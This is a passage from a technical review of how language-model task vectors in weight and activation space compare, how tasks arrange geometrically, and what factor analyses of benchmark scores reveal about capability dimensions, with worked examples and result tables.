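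Unlike the capitals task, a benchmark such as MMLU also mixes questions that require different operations. One may require a historical fact and the next a calculation, though they share a format and a scoring method. A vector averaged over such questions could represent the format better than any ability they require.

A higher benchmark score also doesn't show that a vector contains the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Ding and colleagues' two vectors raised the VQAv2 accuracy of LLaVA-Interleave, another model that takes images, from 27.7% to 76.1%. Without the vectors, the model's most probable next token was the same formatting marker on 99.1% of the questions examined, even though its hidden states already distinguished the types of question. Much of the gain must have come from getting the model to answer at all.

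## Do weight vectors and activation vectors capture the same thing?

A weight task vector captures what training changed in a model, while an activation-space vector captures which task the unchanged model has inferred from its prompt. Because the two have different numbers of entries, researchers have to compare their effects or how each kind arranges a set of tasks. The closest experiments so far compare effects.

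Suppose a model can already answer a country name with its capital when given examples, and fine-tuning teaches it to do so without them. Fine-tuning may only have made the model's existing representation of the task easier to trigger, in which case injecting the right activation vector should have the same effect as the weight change. Or it may have added computation that no injected vector can supply. Which explanation is correct could differ from task to task.

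### Context as a change to the weights

*Learning without training* proves that the effect of a context on a transformer block equals a change to the block's weights. The simplest case is an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron with first weight matrix W, ignoring the residual stream. For one query token, let a be the attention output without the context and a′ the output with it. The context affects the perceptron only by turning Wa into Wa′, so a weight change M can replace the context if

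(W + M)a = Wa′, or equivalently Ma = W(a′ − a)

Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying M by a confirms this, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator. M is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

For example, let W = [1 1; 0 1], a = (2, 1) and a′ = (2, 3). The context adds (0, 2) to the attention output, W turns this into (2, 2), and ‖a‖² is 5. Then

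M = (2, 2)(2, 1)ᵀ / 5 = [0.8 0.4; 0.8 0.4]

Without the context, the changed matrix gives (W + M)a = (5, 3). The original matrix gives the same result with the context.

The change depends on the query. Suppose another query has the attention output (1, −2) without the context, and the context again adds (0, 2). The matrix M computed for the first query maps (1, −2) to (0, 0), so M has no effect for this query. Adding the fixed vector (0, 2) to the attention output would work for both queries only because this example assumes the context shifts both outputs by the same amount.

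The formula requires *a* to be non-zero. With the residual stream included, the equivalent change consists of a low-rank matrix and a vector. *Learning without training* found that, in a ten-layer transformer, outputs with the context and outputs with the changed weights differed by only about one millionth.

This equivalence holds for any context, even one that contains no task, and for untrained weights, so it does not show that a model learns the same thing from examples in a prompt as from fine-tuning on them. The paper's more specific evidence comes from linear regression. With hand-chosen weights and linear attention, reading the examples gives the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on them. In a trained transformer, the weight changes implied by the context pointed in directions similar to those from fine-tuning on the same examples. Neither result extends directly to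 language tasks.

### One change for every query

A weight task vector stays the same for every query, so Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a fixed change that could replace a prompt. They ran Gemma 3 1B with and without the prompt and averaged the differences in attention output to get one vector per layer. They then used least squares to fit one matrix per layer to the changes for individual tokens, and built the vectors and matrices into the model's weights.

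A fixed change can preserve nearly all of a prompt's effect on one task and much less on another. The model added and multiplied short lists of numbers with 100% accuracy using either the prompt or the change. On French-to-English translation, it scored 97.4% with the prompt and 92.7% with the change. On capitals, it scored 79.0% with the prompt and 47.6% with the change.

Mazzawi and colleagues also stored made-up dictionaries this way. Recall was perfect with four entries and 91% with 32, but fell considerably when they worded the questions differently. The model could not have learned these entries in pre-training, so the change must have supplied new information and not just triggered an existing task. These results come from using the vector and matrix together, so they do not show what a vector could store alone.

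### Turning a weight change into a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, went in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned three open models to write in three styles, then multiplied each weight change τ by a strength s. For small s, the hidden state h at a given layer changes approximately as

h(x; θ + sτ) ≈ h(x; θ) + s · ∂h/∂s

with the derivative taken at s = 0. Averaging this derivative over many prompts gives a vector that they can add to the hidden state of the original model.

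They compared this vector with the weight changes themselves and with an ordinary steering vector, which is the average difference between activations on text with and without the style. The table shows how often a classifier found the requested style, averaged over the three models and over requests for one, two or all three styles at once.

| Style | Added weight changes | Vector derived from the weight change | Vector from activation differences |
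|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate analogies | 74.2% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Bullet points | 94.3% | 63.5% | 42.9% |
| Archaic language | 66.1% | 44.2% | 37.3% |
| Average | 78.2% | 42.6% | 27.4% |

The weight changes yielded better vectors than the activation differences, but converting them into vectors lost much of their effect. Comparing the weight changes with their vectors favours the weight changes, because they altered every layer and the vectors acted on only one. The advantage of the weight-derived vectors came largely from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In Gemma 4 E2B, they averaged 31.8%, compared with 31.3% for the best existing steering method.

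Some loss is unavoidable even without these handicaps. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that small weight changes and small activation changes can have matching effects, but that this does not hold in general. Consider a layer that outputs x + F(x), where x comes from the residual stream and F(x) from the multilayer perceptron. Fine-tuning the perceptron's output weights can double its contribution, giving x + 2F(x). To do the same at that layer, an injected vector would have to equal F(x), which a fixed vector cannot do because F(x) varies with the input. Even multiplying the layer's output by a matrix does not easily reproduce the change, because the matrix acts on x and F(x) together.

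### Training vectors instead of weights

An extracted vector can fail because the extraction method is poor, so it is fairer to train the vector on the same data as the weights and then compare them. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added a trainable vector to the residual stream after every layer and left the weights unchanged. They trained these vectors on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and separately trained all the weights in the same way. Each cell gives percentage accuracy before training, with the trained vectors, and after training all the weights.

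| Model | Trained and tested on GSM8K | Trained and tested on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 / 73.8 / 78.9 | 1.5 / 51.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3 / 79.9 / 86.5 | 28.7 / 65.3 / 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 / 70.4 / 76.5 | 0.8 / 22.1 / 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 / 87.2 / 87.2 | 32.5 / 50.8 / 52.4 |

The vectors provide most of the improvement, and in one case they do better than full training. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning skills the model already has. The near-zero starting scores fit this conclusion, since they probably understate what the models could do: a correct answer counted only if it was inside a particular formatting command. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the format.

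But their conclusion assumes that a vector can only amplify existing features, which is doubtful in a nonlinear network. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x − 2) and its input x is always between 0 and 2, so its output is always zero. Adding the constant 2 to the input makes the output equal to x, and the inactive unit now transmits information. A trained vector could have this effect on many units at every layer, and whether that reveals an ability or creates one is partly a matter of definition.

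Adila and colleagues also trained one fixed vector per layer, using six benchmarks that included GSM8K and several tests of reasoning. On average, the vectors scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The largest gap was for Qwen3 4B on ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists, where the vectors reached 65.3% and full fine-tuning reached 77.1%. Replacing the vectors with small matrices, which made the added change depend on the hidden state, raised accuracy to 74.0%. Much of the gap on this task therefore arose because the fixed vectors could not respond differently to different inputs.

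A weight change sometimes amounts to a single vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on data that only hinted at a fact. For example, they trained it on distances from "City 12345" to other cities, then asked which city it was. They used LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights, on a single layer.

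They then measured what this addition contributed to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. At almost every token, the contribution lay along the same direction. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on every task except one about hidden triggers, where all the methods failed the final test. These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can find a solution equivalent to adding a vector, though restricting the fine-tuning to one layer made such a solution more likely.

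The trained vectors differed from those that a simple extraction method would find. In one task, the model learned what a code-named function did. Simple extraction would take the difference between the activations for the function's real name and those for its code name. The trained vectors had low cosine similarity with this difference, and with one another when only the random seed differed. Several quite different directions therefore had similar effects.

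### Function vectors during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on new tasks can make a model worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion weights on sequences of tasks. After each task, they extracted function vectors for several evaluation tasks that were not in the training data.

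On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a described situation continues, Llama 2 7B's accuracy without examples fell from 57.9% to 47.4% after training on a sequence of classification tasks. With five examples in the prompt, it fell from 59.0% to 24.2%. The trained model could still do the task fairly well without examples, but adding them made it worse. This is easier to explain if the examples now triggered the wrong task than if training had erased the ability.

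Changes in the function vectors support this explanation. An evaluation task's vector usually moved away from its original direction when accuracy on that task fell, and moved back when accuracy recovered. On HellaSwag, during training on a sequence of text-generation tasks, similarity to the original vector accounted for 87% of the variation in accuracy when the prompt contained no examples.

Interventions provide causal evidence. In one set of tests, injecting the original function vector into the fine-tuned model raised HellaSwag accuracy by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised HellaSwag accuracy from 39.5% to 49.1%. In each case, Jiang and colleagues reported the best result among five layers, so the recovery looks somewhat larger than it would with a layer chosen in advance.

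They also added two penalties to fine-tuning. One kept the outputs of the function-vector heads close to their previous values, and the other kept the model's predictions close to those of the previous model with the original function vector injected. After the classification sequence with these penalties, Llama 2 7B averaged 53.2 with examples on six evaluation tasks, compared with 27.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.4 before any fine-tuning. It also learned the new tasks slightly better than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore teach new tasks without the usual shift in function vectors.

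These results show that much of the forgotten ability survives in the weights, but they don't explain how the model performs the new tasks. Fine-tuning could leave the old functions intact and add new computation alongside them.

Weight changes can also persist after their effect on behaviour has gone. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models with up to 14 billion weights, which researchers had edited to build in the effect of a steering vector. Further fine-tuning sometimes reversed the steered behaviour but left the edit in place. Comparing the weights alone would have missed this reversal. The study did not test whether the steering direction still influenced the recovered behaviour.

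### Triggering a task or adding computation

Davidson and colleagues found that injecting an instruction vector into some pre-trained models raised accuracy nearly as much as fine-tuning did. This supports the view that fine-tuning makes existing skills easier to trigger.

In Han and colleagues' experiment with binary operations, fine-tuning the last layers raised accuracy without making the task easier to identify, which suggests that fine-tuning added computation. A vector that only identifies the task more clearly would not reproduce this gain, though one trained for the later layers might.

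Skianis and Likas's doubling task, on which fine-tuning worked better than examples in the prompt, is less clear. Fine-tuning may have improved the calculation itself, or the examples may have been a poor way to trigger a calculation the model could already do. Training a vector for each layer on the same sixteen pairs would help separate these explanations. If the vectors matched fine-tuning, the original weights would be enough for the task. If well-trained vectors did no better than the examples, the weight change probably added something that fixed vectors cannot.

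## How are tasks arranged in the space of vectors?

When tasks are mapped using either weight task vectors or activation-space vectors, related tasks tend to lie closer together than unrelated ones. It is less clear whether these maps show a space of skills, because they cover few tasks, several exist only as two-dimensional plots, and the wording of the prompts can produce groups that look like shared skills.

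### What a structured space requires

Suppose a model has vectors for 18 tasks, all the same length and perpendicular to one another. An experimenter could inject each one successfully, but the vectors' arrangement would contain no information about how the tasks are related, because every vector would be equally far from every other. Together they would span 18 dimensions.

In a structured space, related tasks are closer together than unrelated ones, and the same direction connects different pairs of tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this parallelogram pattern with mixed results. The vectors in such a space also span fewer dimensions than there are tasks, because different tasks share the same parts.

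The vectors of n tasks span at most n dimensions, or n − 1 once their average is subtracted, so 18 centred vectors always fit into 17 dimensions, whatever the tasks. If three dimensions reproduced most of the differences between them, that would be strong evidence that the tasks share a simple structure, especially if the vector for a nineteenth task also fitted into those three dimensions.

Yan and colleagues call existing results on this geometry "largely heuristic". Researchers usually define a task vector by the procedure that extracts it, without establishing what it represents.

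### Eight image tasks

Most of the 28 pairs of weight vectors from Ilharco and colleagues' eight CLIP tasks were close to perpendicular. The four main exceptions were pairs of tasks that most people would call related. Three were the pairs among MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, which all involve recognising digits, and the fourth was EuroSAT and RESISC45, which both use satellite images.

The other pairs may still be related. In a model with 100 million weights, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.0001, so a cosine of 0.02 would look like zero in a plot but be 200 times the chance level. Random directions may also be too low a baseline, because all eight vectors come from training the same pre-trained model in similar ways. Fine-tuning on randomly assigned labels would give a fairer baseline.

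### Perpendicular vectors in a shared subspace

Vectors can be perpendicular and still share a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the model has weights. For example, in a model with a million weights, (3, 1, 0, …, 0) and (−1, 3, 0, …, 0) are perpendicular, but both lie in the plane of the first two weights. A third nonzero vector in that plane cannot be perpendicular to both, because its cosine with at least one of them must be about 0.71 or more in magnitude.

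In general, if n vectors lie in k dimensions, and n is larger than k, the root mean square of their cosines is at least

√[(n − k) / (k(n − 1))]

If 500 task vectors lie in a 16-dimensional subspace, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of them must be at least about 0.25. If this figure were 0.05 for 500 weight task vectors, they could not all lie in such a subspace.

But tasks can share directions within a layer without sharing a subspace in this sense. Suppose three tasks make these changes to one weight matrix:

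Δ(A) = [1 0 0; 2 0 0]

Δ(B) = [0 1 0; 0 2 0]

Δ(C) = [0 0 1; 0 0 2]

The three changes are exactly perpendicular when written as lists of six numbers, because no two of them have a non-zero entry in the same place. Yet every column is a multiple of (1, 2), so all three changes add to the layer's output along the same direction and differ only in which inputs they respond to.

### Hundreds of fine-tuned models

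In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for shared directions of this kind in more than 1,200 models. Their largest language experiment used 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, each trained on a different instruction task. For each layer, they put the corresponding matrices from all the adapters side by side, subtracted an average, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the columns varied most. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions captured most of the information.

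They then rebuilt adapters using only these directions. The rebuilt adapters worked well, even for tasks that weren't used to calculate the directions, while adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse. In a similar experiment with about 500 image transformers, projecting the weights of five further models onto 16 shared directions lowered their average accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%.

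As in the three-matrix example, the models share these 16 directions within a layer, but each model has its own table of coefficients, so the directions are not 16 skills. To learn a new image dataset within the shared subspace, Kaushik and colleagues had to train about 10,000 coefficients. This is far fewer than the full model's 86 million weights, but it still allows thousands of independent differences between tasks. Accuracy also fell by different amounts, from 92.8% to 90.1% on CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) and from 98.8% to 90.1% on a set of flowers.

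The results for full weights have another possible explanation. In its simplest form, the method subtracts only an average column, which leaves in place the pre-trained weights that fine-tuned copies of a model share. Part of the subspace shared by 50 versions of Llama 3 8B may therefore come from the original model's weights rather than from fine-tuning. This objection does not apply to the Mistral adapters, which contain only the changes made by fine-tuning. Kaushik and colleagues also prove a theorem about how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks, but they note that the theorem does not show that a small shared subspace exists.

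### A map from adapter weights

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, mapped string operations such as sorting or reversing the letters of a word. They added a LoRA adapter to GPT-2 Large and described each task by its Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in each adapter weight affect the model's predictions on the task's data. Two tasks are close on this map if they depend on the same adapter weights, even if training would change those weights differently.

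The researchers used only layers 10 to 32 of the model's 36, gave each layer equal influence, and subtracted the values for a baseline task that scrambles letters at random, to try to remove what all string tasks have in common. They then plotted the result with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Sorting, formatting and reversal tasks each formed a cluster. They call the geometry imperfect and suspect that GPT-2 Large does some of the tasks too poorly for its adapter weights to be informative.

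In a separate experiment with a small network, the tasks were quadratic functions, ax² + bx + c. Raising a from around 1 to around 2 moved a task in much the same direction on the map as raising it from around 2 to around 3.

However, this direction added little to predictions beyond the help that a nearby known function gave. Ousherovitch and Wang trained a model to predict quadratics with larger values of a than it had seen. Its error was 1,097 when it used both a nearby known function and the shift to the new one, and 1,159 when it used the nearby function alone, a difference within the margin of error. A model that used neither had an error of about 105,000.

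### Clusters in activations

Hendel and colleagues plotted 50 activation vectors for each task, and each task's vectors formed a cluster. They also measured distances in the original space of LLaMA 7B's hidden states. Vectors for the same task were closer together there than vectors for different tasks, so the separation between tasks is not an artefact of the plot. Their evidence that tasks of one category lie near each other is weaker, because it comes only from a plot.

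A flat plot generally cannot show all the distances between many tasks correctly. At most three points on a page can be equally far apart, so a plot of 18 equally distant tasks would have to put some closer together than others, and a reader might take these for related tasks. t-SNE is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours and gives little weight to longer distances. It can show that 50 vectors belong together, but the gap between two clusters is a poor guide to how different the tasks are.

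A better test would use the original vectors and compare the average cosine similarity between tasks in the same category with the average between tasks in different categories. Repeating the calculation with shuffled category labels would show how large a difference arises by chance.

Even a real difference between categories may have little to do with skills. The vectors for two translation tasks may be close because both tasks require English answers, and those for letter tasks may be close because their dummy queries are single letters, which still influence the hidden state at the arrow.

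### When clusters merge

In *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025) studied vectors for three relations: "less than" for ordinary numbers, "less than" for binary numbers, and "divides". A prompt for "less than" contained k examples from a sequence (such as 1 < 2, 2 < 3), then a question about numbers up to c steps (the "complexity") beyond the examples. For each pair of k and c, the researchers kept the examples the same, asked Llama 3 ten different questions, and saved one hidden state per question.

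In t-SNE plots, prompts with few examples or low complexity formed separate clusters, which merged as the number of examples or the complexity increased. The clusters began to overlap at about 40 examples for "less than" and merged beyond about 60 for "divides". Dutta and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning has reached its limit. They support this with a theorem that treats the examples as an implicit weight change whose rank is at most min(k, d), where k is the number of examples and d is the number of entries in a hidden state. Once k exceeds d, further examples add nothing new. In a small transformer with d = 16, performance leveled off beyond about 16 examples.

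The theorem cannot explain the merging in Llama 3, though, because the model's hidden states have thousands of entries and the prompts had at most 100 examples. There are simpler explanations. All the clusters for one relation represent the same task, so their vectors should become more alike as the examples make the task clearer. At low k, a separate cluster may reflect only the particular list of examples that all ten of its prompts shared. And as c grows, the questions come from wider ranges of numbers, which overlap more. So the merging does not show that the model has lost information about the task.

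### Subtracting the mean

Hidden states tend to be offset from zero in a consistent direction, as *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) explains. This shared offset can make the cosine similarity of unrelated tasks very high. Suppose four tasks have the following vectors, in which the first entry is the offset:

French to English = (10, 2, 1)

Spanish to English = (10, 2, −1)

plurals = (10, −2, 1)

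past tenses = (10, −2, −1)

The mean is (10, 0, 0). Subtracting it changes the cosines considerably.

| Pair of tasks | Original cosine | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| French to English, Spanish to English | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| French to English, plurals | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| French to English, past tenses | 0.90 | −1.00 |

All four tasks look nearly the same by their original cosines, but centring the vectors separates translation from grammar. Centring alone makes the average cosine between these four tasks −1/3, so a cosine of −1 does not show that translation is the opposite of forming past tenses.

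The result also depends on which tasks are in the collection. Without past tenses, the mean is (10, 0.67, 0.33), and the cosine between the two translation tasks falls from 0.60 to 0.32, although neither vector has changed. Subtracting the mean of a large sample of ordinary text instead avoids this, because that mean is the same for every collection, but it may leave in features that all the task prompts share, such as a list format.

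Subtracting the mean can also make a vector work better. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) tested averaged hidden states from GPT-J on six of Todd and colleagues' tasks. Subtracting the mean hidden state for some training text before injecting the vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 29.2% to 45.7%.

### Grouping by the form of the question

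In *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, Du (2026) tried to detect unanswerable questions from hidden states before a model responds, using three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and questions about mathematics, facts and Python code. For each prompt, Du averaged the final layer's hidden states over all the tokens and subtracted the mean over all prompts. The resulting vectors grouped most strongly by type of question, with mathematics, facts and code in separate regions in all three models.

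In an earlier part of the study, the groups were mathematics, facts and questions with unknown answers. The centres of the mathematics and fact groups had a cosine of about −0.84, which Du describes as nearly orthogonal. In fact, a cosine of −0.84 means that they point in nearly opposite directions, and subtracting the mean may be enough to explain it. If the three groups are equally large, their centred averages m, f and u add up to zero, so m = −(f + u). If f and u are also equally long and have cosine c, then

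cos(m, f) = −√[(1 + c) / 2]

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the fact and unknown groups was 0.41, which gives a cosine of −0.84 between the mathematics and fact groups. The negative value therefore does not necessarily mean that the model represents mathematics and facts as opposites.

Du concludes that the geometry mainly encodes the form of a question. But the questions also differed in subject and in the abilities they required, so the groups could reflect any of these differences. Form alone does not explain some results. Of 50 unanswerable mathematics questions, 19 were closer to the centre of the fact group in all three models. Many of these asked for things such as the largest prime, and each kept the wording of an answerable question except for one element.

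Averaging over all the tokens also makes the vector depend heavily on the question's wording, more than a task vector from the last token would. But task vectors also depend on the form of the prompt, as Opiełka and colleagues found with function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

### How many dimensions do related tasks need?

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested directly whether a few dimensions carry the information that distinguishes related tasks. They start from a model of linear regression in which every task has weights

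w = Uβ

The matrix U has r columns, which are the same for all tasks, and β contains r numbers specific to one task. If r is much smaller than the number of inputs, a learner mainly has to estimate β, which takes fewer examples than estimating all of w. The proof assumes, among other things, that the irrelevant parts of the input are nearly uncorrelated with the relevant ones.

If a language model learns in a similar way, a small subspace of its hidden states should be enough to restore a task. The researchers tested this in Llama 3 8B with relations from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. They ran the model on prompts with consistent examples and on corrupted prompts, and then replaced only part of the hidden state in the corrupted run:

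h(new) = h(corrupted) + P[h(clean) − h(corrupted)]

Here P projects onto the chosen subspace. Replacing 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to the corruption, while replacing the remaining 4,000 or so restored none of it. When the inserted part came from a different relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation. Random subspaces of the same size and subspaces from a different task had little effect.

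This is stronger evidence than a plot because the researchers intervened on the model. It shows that the usable information is concentrated in few dimensions, but the number of dimensions, 70, is not a count of skills. Subspaces from other tasks failed, which suggests that this one is not common to all tasks. Tang and colleagues also caution that changing a subspace can steer a model even if the model does not normally use that subspace for the task.

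Dimensions are also hard to interpret as skills. In their linear model, Tang and colleagues prove that data from at least r sufficiently varied tasks determine the subspace, but not a particular set of axes within it. Suppose three tasks have coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). We could describe the first two tasks as using one skill each, and the third as combining both. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0). Now the third task uses a single skill, and the other two are mixtures. Both descriptions fit the same vectors and give the same predictions, so we cannot tell from the geometry alone which axes are the skills.

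## What capability dimensions do benchmark scores yield?

Factor analyses of benchmark scores usually yield one dominant dimension that affects nearly all benchmarks, and sometimes several smaller ones whose number depends on the method. Researchers disagree about whether the dominant dimension is a general ability or mostly reflects differences in models' size and age. The smaller dimensions are hard to name because different sets of axes fit the data equally well, as in Tang and colleagues' linear model.

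### From a table of scores to factors

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Factor analysis explains the correlations by a few hidden variables, called factors. For one model, it assumes

x = Lf + e

Here x contains the model's benchmark scores and f its factor scores. L is a table of loadings, the weight of each factor in each benchmark score. The last term, e, covers whatever is specific to one benchmark, such as confusing wording or chance.

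If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between benchmarks a and b is the sum of the products of their loadings:

r(a, b) = L(a, 1)L(b, 1) + L(a, 2)L(b, 2) + …

Suppose two mathematics benchmarks each load 0.8 on a general factor and 0.4 on a mathematics factor. They correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80. Two reading benchmarks with the same loadings on the general factor and a reading factor also correlate at 0.80. A mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. All four look closely related, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.64 is easy to overlook.

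Removing the general factor makes the difference clear. Each benchmark then has 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of its variance left. The two mathematics benchmarks still share 0.4² = 0.16, so their remaining correlation is 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44. The remaining correlation between mathematics and reading is 0.

### Choosing the axes and the number of factors

The same four benchmarks can be described without a general factor. Suppose the mathematics benchmarks load 0.894 on a mathematics factor only, the reading benchmarks load 0.894 on a reading factor only, and the two factors correlate at 0.8. Benchmarks of the same kind then correlate at 0.894² = 0.80, and benchmarks of different kinds at 0.894² × 0.8 = 0.64, as before. We therefore cannot tell from the correlations whether there is one general ability or two related ones.

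Researchers choose among equally good sets of axes by rotating them to find a set in which each benchmark has only a few large loadings. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin rotation lets them correlate. After an oblimin rotation, a general ability may show up only as a correlation between the factors.

Researchers often use the eigenvalues of the correlation table to decide how many factors to keep. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction, in units of a single benchmark's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps the directions with eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis keeps those with eigenvalues larger than expected from random data of the same size.

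In the example, the eigenvalues are 3.08, 0.52, 0.20 and 0.20. Both rules keep one factor, even though the example has separate mathematics and reading factors by construction. The first direction accounts for 77% of the variance (3.08/4), so finding that one factor explains about 75% of the variance does not rule out narrower abilities.

Principal component analysis is a related method that leaves out the term e. It finds the directions with the most total variance, so a component can mostly reflect one benchmark that has a lot of variance of its own. Factor analysis uses only the variance that benchmarks share. In the example, the strongest factor explains 72% of the total variance but 90% of the shared variance, while the first principal component explains 77% of the total. Percentages from different studies are often not comparable because they depend on the method and on whether they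 are shares of total or shared variance.

### From one factor to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were the first to apply factor analysis to large language models, and Ilić and Gignac (2024) followed with a much larger sample. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, a paper originally titled *IQ Test for LLMs*, kept the most factors. Two further studies try to separate ability from a model's size or age: Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

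| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | How the number of factors was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures specified in advance | 2, one of them general |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
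| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The studies use different models, benchmarks and rules, so the numbers in the last column are not estimates of the same quantity.

### Comprehension, language modelling and reasoning

Burnell and colleagues used results from HELM, a collection of tests that includes question answering, summarising and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Their comprehension factor explained 33% of the variance and loaded on tasks such as summarising news articles. The language-modelling factor explained 31% and loaded on predicting the next word in ordinary text. The reasoning factor explained 17% and loaded on mathematics problems and abstract patterns.

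The factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. This is evidence for more than one dimension, because a change in a single ability would move both scores in the same direction.

The sample is very small, though, and the model fitted poorly. Its error was 0.26 on a measure where the usual upper limit is 0.10. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and found nearly the same three groups of tasks.

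The repetition does not remove the influence of a few unusual models. Two closely related models, InstructGPT davinci-002 and davinci-003, scored 3.11 and 3.58 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. Based on the published scores, they account for about 78% of the variance in reasoning, so the factor may mostly describe how these two versions of one model differed from the other models in 2022. The smallest InstructGPT model accounts for more than half of the variance in language modelling.

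The names of the factors are also questionable. Recognising toxic comments loaded 0.83 on the "reasoning" factor, about as much as some of the reasoning tasks. The next-word tests required something different from most other tasks, but they were also scored differently, so the language-modelling factor could partly reflect the scoring.

### A general factor

Ilić and Gignac started from a theory of human intelligence. According to Kearns, they assigned tests to abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. A simpler structure did fit, with a general factor that loaded on every test (average loading 0.81) and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

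Other collections of tests give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the total variance, with loadings above 0.76 on every benchmark. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one principal component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. These studies are good evidence that models' scores rise and fall together, but weaker evidence that only one ability exists, since the example with separate mathematics and reading factors gives almost the same percentages.

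### Eight named skills

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and used language models to name the resulting factors. These included general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that looked alike often loaded most heavily on different factors. This was true of TriviaQA and GPQA, which are both question-answering tests, though GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

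The factors were stable when the sample changed. Removing 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees, and removing any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. Keeping only six or seven factors instead of eight rotated them by 43 to 60 degrees. So the eight factors are a reproducible summary of this table of scores, but they depend on the choice to keep eight.

Some of the factors are weak or oddly named. No task loads more than 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement, so it explains at most about 14% of the variance in any task that loads positively on it. The knowledge test MMLU loads 0.64 on a factor named after fine-grained entailment and bias, so a factor's name can be misleading even when the factor is stable.

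Maimon and colleagues also compared their factors with principal components. Beyond the first factor and first component, the two sets agreed only partly, and several components depended mainly on a single task. They checked both sets against Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. For 13 models, the average factor score correlated with the ranking at 0.73, compared with 0.28 for the average component score. The plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86.

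### Components for predicting new results

Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal components to forecast performance, a method they call observational scaling laws. Ordinary scaling laws relate performance to the size of a model or the computation used to train it. As Kearns describes the newer method, it first reduces 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three components. Together these explained 96.7% of the variance, about 80% of it from the first alone. The method then assumes

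s = t log(c) + v

b = σ(β · s + α)

Here s is a model's position on the three components, c is its training computation, and b is its score on the benchmark to be predicted. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Models from the same family, such as different sizes of Llama 3.1, have the same t and v, so families can differ in how efficiently they turn computation into performance.

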